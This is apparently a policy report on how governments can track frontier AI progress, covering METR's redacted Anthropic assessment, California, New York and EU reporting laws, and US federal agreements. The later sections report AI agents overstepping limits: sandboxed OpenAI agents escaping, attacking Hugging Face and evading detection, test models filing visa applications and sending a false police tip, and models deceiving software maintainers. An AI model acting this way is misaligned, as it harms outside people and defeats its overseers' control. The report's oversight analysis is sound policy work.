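Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Staff also described early signs of AI working more autonomously in some parts of model training, though METR's account mostly concerns AI that helps people. The finding about bottlenecks may matter more to a government than the estimate of the current pace, because it helps the government judge how much time it has left to prepare. It is also the hardest finding for outsiders to check, since Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, according to Mowshowitz.

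### A public conclusion with private evidence

Under the agreement, METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR had the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. METR reported that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

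Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He gave the same reason for them, the risk of helping rivals, and added that the details were commercially sensitive. The risk is a serious reason, since anyone who fears that AI is advancing too quickly should not want every competitor to get a detailed account of what made Anthropic faster. But a company could give the same reason for redacting its most embarrassing failures if they appeared in the same files. METR recorded the reason without endorsing it and said, in a passage Brinsa quotes, that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

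METR published the index analysis with its alternatives, and this alone supports some acceleration, though the amount could be anywhere from slight to nearly threefold. Readers can also give some weight to METR's overall judgement, because METR saw the hidden evidence and still thought a figure of about two was the most likely.

How much to trust such testimony depends on how likely METR would have been to say the same thing if it were false. Some signs are reassuring. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it was not confirming its own prediction. METR also described, at least in general terms, every redaction that was important to its conclusions, and included a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

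Nobody outside can reanalyse the evidence. METR says that much of the redacted material could plausibly be read in several ways, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret it. Another competent team with the same files might have estimated 1.5. The overall estimate is therefore less informative than a published dataset with the same average would be.

Anthropic's August risk report shows how much can depend on the private version. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". By Brinsa's account, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97,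 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public sentence in August was not false, but a reader would hardly have guessed from it that the company itself was unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold.

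Simplified versions of METR's finding then spread. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) carried a summary saying that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before, without mentioning the range or well-specified tasks. An official who read only the summary would have been much too confident.

More people could see the evidence without everyone seeing it. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report, by subpoena if necessary. Delayed publication would also help. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies give some sensitive facts about their internal models to auditors and regulators first and publish them a little later. The same could work for an assessment. Much of what would help a rival in November 2026 should be out of date a year or two later, and a fixed date for lifting the redactions would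 let others check METR's judgement while the question still mattered.

### Earlier reviews and proposed standards

METR's arrangements with companies have changed quickly. In October 2025, for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. For its review of the February 2026 report, METR saw non-public evidence but did not judge whether Anthropic was right to withhold it. By November, METR could tell readers how much its conclusions depended on what Anthropic had removed.

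The *Frontier Risk Report* of early 2026 was broader and shallower than the November assessment. It covered four companies over a single month, from 16 February to 16 March, and mainly concerned whether AI agents inside them could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly robust. The companies also supplied information about the pace of progress. METR tried not to invite comparisons between them on capability or safety, though a government trying to find out which laboratory is moving fastest would want such comparisons.

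METR considered it a real improvement on earlier agreements that no company had the right to approve the public report. But each company could decide what METR disclosed about it, and until it approved the release of its information, it could withdraw without any announcement. If a company with bad results had withdrawn, the report on the four that stayed would have looked more reassuring than the industry deserved, and readers would not have known that a fifth had taken part. There is no sign that this happened, but the arrangement prevented anyone from ruling it out.

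METR said that its need for good relations with the companies affected how it designed the pilot and which redactions it challenged. It also acknowledged sometimes leaving out unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stood by its conclusions, but wanted future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

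Others have proposed such standards, partly to support compliance reviews, in which an outsider examines whether a laboratory is following its published safety policy. Charnock and colleagues, citing Homewood and colleagues (2025), argue that outsiders can find breaches and weaknesses that developers overlook. They also mention evidence that employees tend to do better work when they expect an audit. A compliance review can directly address speed when the policy contains a speed threshold, as Anthropic's does. METR's review of the August report was in effect such a review, and its answer was more useful than a general verdict on the company's safety would have been.

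Charnock and colleagues cite a 2026 paper on auditing by Brundage and colleagues for the point that unannounced internal models may account for a disproportionate share of a company's risk. An audit tied to each public release would miss them. For the same reason, METR designed its *Frontier Risk Report* to cover whole companies at regular intervals. It tentatively planned to repeat the report in late 2026.

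A standard also has to specify what the assessor gets to see. Charnock and colleagues suggest asking how long internal models typically run without human steering, from seconds to days, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They also suggest that companies disclose whether they have tested a model's ability to fool its monitors. At the moment each negotiation starts more or less from scratch. If every laboratory had to answer the same questions, assessors at different companies could compare notes, at least in confidence.

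### Who pays, who chooses and who is available

METR took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it did accept free tokens to use Anthropic's models, which it spent mostly on analysing data. METR says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also provided access and tokens, which it uses in its wider research and engineering. This is a much weaker tie than a fee, but METR's work would be harder and more expensive if the companies stopped providing this support.

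The companies also choose their assessors. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks, and Accenture, a consulting firm. It has also held early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Those criteria are sensible, but Anthropic decides who meets them. Like other signatories of the White House accord, it has promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but that promise alone does not stop a company from choosing a lenient one.

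Anthropic's record with METR counts somewhat in the company's favour. Anthropic invited METR back after the May review had called the company's evidence inadequate, and then let METR publish that an official threshold might have been crossed. A company that only wanted approval would probably have chosen another assessor, but a government needs an arrangement that works with that kind of company too.

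*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) is the harshest criticism of the arrangement. The essay appeared in September, after Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. It argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it lacks independence, staff, and any authority that Anthropic could not take away. Its case against METR's independence starts with METR's own disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some laboratory staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

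METR's critical findings show that these ties have not made it a mouthpiece, but it might still have written a different report without the ties. METR admits that relationships influenced some of its decisions in the spring. Clear recusal rules would help and would impose very little burden.

The same ties might also lead someone who distrusts the AI safety movement to suspect the opposite, that its members exaggerate how fast AI is progressing because rapid progress would support their calls for regulation. METR's best-known experiment is decent evidence against this, since it found that AI slowed programmers down. An official could guard against both kinds of bias by asking a second team, with different social ties and expectations, to examine the same files.

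That second team would be hard to find. The November assessment took several people a combined total of a little over half a year. At the same intensity, covering five laboratories all year round would need only 12 or 13 full-time assessors, but they must understand frontier training well enough to spot a misleading metric, have no stake in the laboratories, and be willing to turn down their job offers. METR's few qualified staff are also in demand elsewhere, since the organisation works with the UK AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office.

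Bringing in consultants or engineers from other companies would add assessors, but not necessarily ones who can do this work. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would also ease the shortage of skilled assessors, because a less experienced team could rerun a standard analysis and leave the interpretation to the few who can do it well.

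More people would not give METR authority. Anthropic can refuse a request, redact an answer or end the arrangement, and METR's main recourse is to tell the public. That threat gives METR some leverage over a company that has staked its reputation on openness, but much less over a laboratory that never invited an assessor in. METR also cannot produce an estimate for a company whose data it has not seen, however skilled its staff are.

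## Reports that the law already requires

METR could study Anthropic's data only because Anthropic agreed, but a legal duty to report also applies to unwilling companies. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act impose such duties on developers of the most powerful models, or soon will. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

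The two state laws, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), share most of their wording. The European law has a lower compute threshold and much larger fines.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (European Union) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
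| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million a year | $500 million a year | None |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission's AI Office |
| Regular summaries on internal use | Every three months | Every three months | None |
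| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, under the Code of Practice |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### California

SB 53 covers anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started to. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can't stay below the threshold by training its model in stages.

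The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. The risk must be foreseeable, and a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

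A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages these risks, including those from internal use. Whenever it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

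The most useful documents for monitoring a laboratory are the summaries that California requires large developers to send to its Office of Emergency Services. They cover any assessment of catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of frontier models, and are due every three months unless the developer tells the office in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule. The state's public-records law doesn't apply to the summaries, and the office must restrict them to staff who need to know. The law that requires them expressly lets officials pass incident reports to the federal government, but it doesn't mention passing on the summaries. That could keep them from the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which could make good use of them.

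Incident reports are short and give the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The state's Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to file a document, makes a misleading statement about its risks, doesn't report an incident or breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million, about what OpenAI spent on cloud computing every half hour in 2025. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

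The revenue threshold is a more serious weakness. A laboratory that sold nothing and used its best models only for research would never owe the state a summary of its internal use, unless it had an affiliate with enough revenue to put it over the threshold. Yet outsiders would find that laboratory's progress harder to follow than any other's.

### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The act's definitions of catastrophic risk and of a reportable incident are nearly identical to those in California's law, but it gives officials more power.

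The 72 hours for reporting an incident start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has happened, so a developer can't delay the deadline by prolonging its own investigation. A developer needs the new office's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months. The office may share those summaries with other government bodies.

Large developers must register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. They must file a statement naming their main owners and contact people, renew it at least every two years, and pay a share of the office's costs. Officials will learn from the register which companies to watch but, as Kwon and Casper point out, not which models those companies run internally or how capable the models are.

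The act applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. Any product on general sale will meet that condition, but the act may not cover a model that runs only on servers in other states, for staff in San Francisco.

### The European Union

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under Article 52, the company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or of learning that it will. Companies book large training runs months ahead, so the notice could arrive before training finishes. Neither state law requires notice of a coming training run.

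The company must also keep technical documentation of the training process, the compute used and the test results, and give it to the AI Office on request. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. Signatories write a general Safety and Security Framework and, for each model they put on the market, a detailed Model Report on its abilities and evaluations.

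The AI Office has the strongest powers of the three regulators. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the act, it can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model and its source code. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, which is enough to matter to a frontier laboratory.

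### Models that only staff use

Product law usually starts to apply when a company sells something. In their January 2026 paper, Kwon and Casper found gaps in how each of the new AI laws covers models that a company uses but never sells.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply when a company places a model on the market, which on a plain reading excludes a model that only its staff use. Kwon and Casper think the act still covers most such models indirectly, because it also applies to AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use. Under one of the act's recitals, the explanatory notes that guide its interpretation, a model built into such a system counts as placed on the market. A laboratory's coding agent is a model with tools and access to the company's code, so it should qualify as such a system. The act exempts systems made solely for scientific research,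 but Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up the development of commercial models doesn't fall under that exemption.

They acknowledge that the limits of these provisions are untested, and the act's wording makes their reading less certain. The same recital excludes models used for purely internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A laboratory could claim that its research agents fit this description. A regulator could reply, more convincingly, that an agent that builds the next product is clearly essential to it. The definition of putting a system into service also refers to use in the Union, so an agent that works only for staff in California might be outside the act.

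Even if the act covers an internal model, the AI Office learns much less about it than about a product. The detailed Model Report is due when the company places the model on the market. Until then, officials mainly have the general framework, which describes the company's procedures, and reports of any serious incidents. They can demand more information, but they first have to know there is something to ask about.

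The American state laws address internal use more directly, though they still tie public reports to a model's release outside the company. Developers must explain in their frameworks how they review risks before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of staff using the model, the number of hours it is used or how much the company relies on the results.

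Three months is also a long interval for AI systems that change every day. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily through February while connecting it to new tools. By March the system may be much more capable, but if the company considers each change minor, its own rules may not require disclosure before the next summary. If Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, as METR estimated, it now makes about as much progress in three months as it used to make in six.

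### What officials learn about speed

None of these laws requires a laboratory to report how fast its research is going. IFP notes that the two state laws require no disclosures specific to automated research. A company doesn't have to report how it divides its compute, how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones or how much of its research AI leads.

Some of this could still appear in the quarterly summaries. Anthropic's assessments discuss speed because its safety policy treats a doubling in the pace of progress as a warning threshold. A company without such a threshold in its policy could double its pace and send California an accurate summary that doesn't mention the change, because faster research isn't on the law's list of catastrophic risks. The law also requires only a summary. If Anthropic's summary had used the wording of its public August risk report, state officials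 wouldn't have learned how close the company thought it was to its threshold.

The EU's records are better for measuring inputs. An official with the compute figures for every large model could calculate how quickly each company's training runs are growing. The official could also compare those figures with test results to estimate how much of the improvement comes from better methods. But the figures are most reliable for models already on sale in Europe, so this analysis would describe the laboratories as they were some months earlier.

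Incident reports may also provide evidence of progress. If models start to defeat controls that used to work, they have probably become more capable. A rising number of incidents is harder to interpret, because the company might be running more agents or monitoring them better. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. New York's first summary is due a year later.

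### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 showed how little the state laws require a company to report. The California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI in November, and its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack in some detail. No court has yet tested these allegations.

OpenAI was testing experimental models in a sandbox, a sealed environment meant to keep them away from other systems. To study what the models could do, it had left out or removed many of the safeguards it builds into its products. Agents running on these models reached the public internet, and hundreds of them coordinated an attack on Hugging Face that lasted about two and a half days. According to IFP, the agents also took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters.

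OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. The complaint alleges that over the preceding weeks OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping and misusing other people's computers. It also alleges that OpenAI and outsiders have since identified similar attacks, including some on foreign government databases that hold health information.

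IFP argues that neither California's nor New York's law would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. That is certainly true of New York's, because the RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 2027. If it had been in force, the answer would have been the same as in California, because both laws define a "critical safety incident" the same way.

Most of that definition depends on serious harm. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Any other harm counts only if a catastrophic risk has materialised, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face was a clear loss of control, but there are no reports that it injured anyone or came close to that level of damage.

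IFP doesn't discuss the remaining part of the definition, which requires no injury. Under it, a developer must report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents certainly got around its controls, but it is less clear whether they used deception. Breaking out through a software flaw isn't necessarily deceptive, but hiding the escape from OpenAI's monitors would be.

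The exception for tests probably wouldn't have helped OpenAI, because a test of hacking ability isn't designed to make a model deceive its developer. It could also be hard to deny that the risk had risen, because hundreds of agents had attacked an outside company for days without OpenAI noticing. OpenAI could reply that the damage was far from catastrophic. IFP is probably right about California, but that depends partly on what the agents did to avoid detection, and the best evidence of that is in OpenAI's logs.

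California's officials seem to have agreed with IFP. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The European rules look stricter. The Code of Practice requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches at any stage of a model's life, even for models they never release. This requirement would have covered OpenAI's experimental models only if the AI Act applied to them.

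A stricter definition alone wouldn't have brought a prompt report. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, and OpenAI learned of this one from its victim. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) mentions testimony to Congress from evaluators such as METR that many companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them. If those methods fail, the company won't know there is an incident to report.

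### What officials obtained afterwards

The states then tried to get the information by other means. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office announced that 15 states were demanding answers from OpenAI about the attack (*Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). California opened a formal investigation the same month and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI itself said in August that California should amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026).

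In the investigation, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint doesn't explain how serious most of these cases were, and some may have been trivial. Still, a regulator judging whether a laboratory can contain its newest models would want to know about all of them, but SB 53 would require reports only of those that met its narrow definition.

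On 16 November California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, as Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. The complaint describes OpenAI's response to the state's subpoenas as a "smattering" of public information and blog posts, along with redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. SB 53 might still be relevant, because it allows a penalty when a large developer breaks its published framework, and the state alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If those policies were part of the framework, OpenAI could be liable under SB 53 even though it had no duty to report the attack. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since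 2 August.

### Making the reports more useful

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published six days before the lawsuit, presents SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies then verify what the companies say. *Trust but Verify* stresses that California's early choices will shape how it manages AI risks for years. The state has to decide which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and which incidents deserve attention first.

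The law relies more on trust than on verification. Kwon and Casper found no independent means of checking the companies' summaries in either state law, and the text of SB 53 supports their finding. It bans misleading statements and requires companies to keep unredacted copies of what they publish, but it doesn't let the Office of Emergency Services inspect a laboratory or test a model. In practice, verification depends on the Attorney General's general power to investigate, which in OpenAI's case led to months of correspondence and then a lawsuit.

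Carnegie's report also recognises that SB 53 is only a first step. It says California will need to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI, make sure companies report enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One of its writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services, so some of these ideas may influence how the state applies the law. Another has since joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI.

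The simplest improvement would be to make companies report any loss of control that reaches external systems, even if no one is hurt. For that, California's legislature would have to change SB 53's definition of an incident. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update which models and developers the law covers, but the law doesn't require it to make a recommendation on what counts as an incident.

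New York may be able to move faster. The RAISE Act lets its new office write rules and consider additional reporting requirements that would "facilitate safety and transparency". The office could require laboratories to report every loss of control during testing, and perhaps also how much of their research their models perform. A company might object that the speed of its research isn't a safety matter, but Anthropic would find that hard to argue because its own safety policy treats speed as a warning sign.

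## Access that laboratories grant governments by agreement

The federal government has no frontier AI law like California's or New York's, so its officials usually see an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. During 2026 the Trump administration negotiated several such agreements, putting considerable pressure on developers. By May the leading companies were cooperating with a White House plan, partly "to avoid more draconian steps", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

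### Review before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It gave officials up to 30 days to review a model, down from 90 in an earlier version. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) noted that Politico called the change a victory for the industry.

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) makes the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer may ask whether a model still in development qualifies. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the company and the government choose together. Because these partners get the model before the public does, officials could have it for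 more than a month before its public release. The order includes confidentiality and intellectual property protections for companies, and a statement that nothing in this part of it authorises compulsory licensing.

Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) pointed out that the policy was more about cybersecurity and national security than AI safety in general. This limits its use for monitoring progress, because a model that was much better at designing experiments but no better at hacking might never qualify for review. The NSA's tests would probably detect a very large jump in AI research ability, since research and hacking both depend heavily on programming, but they were not designed to do so.

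On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. It used export controls, which normally govern the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. The companies therefore negotiated the details of a voluntary review knowing that officials could stop a model by other means.

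The administration presented those details to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House on 4 August. The companies agreed to the details, but the administration has not published them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, compiled the main points from people familiar with the talks and from other press reports. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national-security risk, though her source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Several officials share the review, and no single agency is in charge.

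Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, appear to be outside the framework. Officials can still download such a model on the day it is released and test it without anyone's permission. They lose the advance warning, but the Chinese companies that release most of the best open models would have been very unlikely to volunteer for an American review anyway.

Under one reported term, a submitted model would stay in a high-security environment during the review, and the company's own employees would have limited access to it. Nolan reads this as a possible restriction on internal deployment, which earlier proposals had mostly ignored. If she is right, a laboratory that submitted a model would lose the model's help with research for up to a month, and would have a strong reason to submit it as late as possible. But the term may apply only to the copy under review, and the public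 can't tell because the text is secret.

Several critics objected to the secrecy, including De Mooy (2026) in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, said that a rulebook only the companies can read doesn't work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes regulation, complained of a "de facto licensing regime" created in secret. Officials have good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, since a company could train a model to score badly on them, but that doesn't explain why they also withhold the definitions, the list of trusted partners and the rules for staff access.

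### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI business. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. On the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so several of the names that follow use the new term.

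*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an external auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from all three. The accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

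| Layer | Next step | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Technical controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | 31 December 2026 |
| Technical controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

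Companies face no penalty for missing these dates, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The wording is also loose. Each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet in January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

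The auditors have no deadline either. METR took eleven weeks to assess Anthropic, a company it already knew well. An auditor hired on 31 December would have a month before the board committee met, so most committees will probably review compliance at their first meeting without a completed audit. The companies also choose and pay the auditors, which creates problems of independence.

The promise to monitor models' abilities during training is the most useful one for a government trying to follow progress. A company that keeps it will have a dated record of how each model improved, long before release. But under the four layers, that record goes to the company's own board, and none of the layers requires the company to show it to an official. In November the administration had still not said how it would check whether the companies were keeping their promises.

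### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to oversee this work, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon.

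The Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists these as threats to computer systems and vital infrastructure, the misuse of biology and other technologies that also have peaceful uses, and "model control and accountability". The list does not include the speed of AI research, though the advisers could perhaps cover it under the third heading.

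Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, are to run a working group on the accord. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may also let the companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have such a body, which can fine its members and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton once led. An AI body with similar powers would be much stronger than the accord.

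Michael has the job most relevant to monitoring. He is to build a reporting system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safety rules) and other issues (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Officials could also use it to collect regular figures on research, but nothing announced so far suggests that they will.

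The Force had begun demanding reports before it had a charter. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had filled in 20 visa applications on the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them. Another Anthropic model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. On 9 October the Force's leaders said in a statement that immediate disclosure of incidents was "not optional" for AI companies and that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) prints the statement in full.

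Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the demand a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The demand is also much broader than the state laws. It covers any incident involving a company's models, even a false police tip, which falls far short of California's definition of a critical safety incident. But California can fine a company that fails to report, while the Force named no penalty. The Force's leaders cited the agreement that Trump had "secured" with the laboratories, although none of that agreement's four layers involves reporting incidents to the government.

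A stricter reporting deadline would not have brought the news much sooner. About five months passed between the first visa application and the call to the State Department, but Anthropic discovered the incidents only in late September, perhaps two weeks before the call. Most of the delay occurred because the company's own monitoring had missed them.

### CAISSI's money and independence

The government's specialists in testing AI models work at the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The June order gave CAISSI no role of its own. A department spokesperson declined to tell Axios' *AI+ Government* why.

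CAISI receives only $10 million a year, according to an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre hired a director in April who left within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute now runs it as acting director. Other staff have also left.

CAISI could still afford the dozen or so assessors needed to cover five laboratories as closely as METR covered Anthropic. Even at $400,000 each, they would cost about $5 million, half the centre's budget. Hiring them would be harder, because the laboratories pay far more than the civil service and the centre's leadership is unsettled. Large-scale testing would also need more computing power than $10 million can buy.

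CAISSI's independence is in doubt as well. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. They would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited Kratsios to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office.

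Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings that the industry dislikes. Supporters of the change reply that being closer to the president might give the centre more influence, and perhaps more money. Both could happen. Officials who can stop a model should hear quickly from the people who tested it, but an informal arrangement leaves no clear record of what the testers found and who asked them to change it. An administration might prefer reassuring results to protect the industry, or alarming ones to restrain a particular company.

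The best protection would be for CAISSI to publish its reports on how safely AI systems perform, but it has stopped doing so. Congress began asking why in August. There may be an innocent explanation, since a centre that keeps losing its directors will struggle to get anything approved, but outsiders can't now check its work. ABC News contrasts this with car safety, where federal researchers crash cars into walls and share the results. Those researchers can also buy the cars they test, while CAISSI can't buy a model that isn't on sale yet.

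### What Britain's institute publishes

The UK AI Security Institute also relies on companies' consent, because no British law requires them to hand over a model before release. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISI's. It publishes results even when they are unfavorable to the companies.

In July 2026, during the institute's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, tried to manipulate people who maintain software there, and sent deceptive emails. The institute said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours and were not separate incidents. Nolan reports that the institute also disclosed that it had contributed by deliberately giving the models internet access and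 switching off important safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. It is now building better controls.

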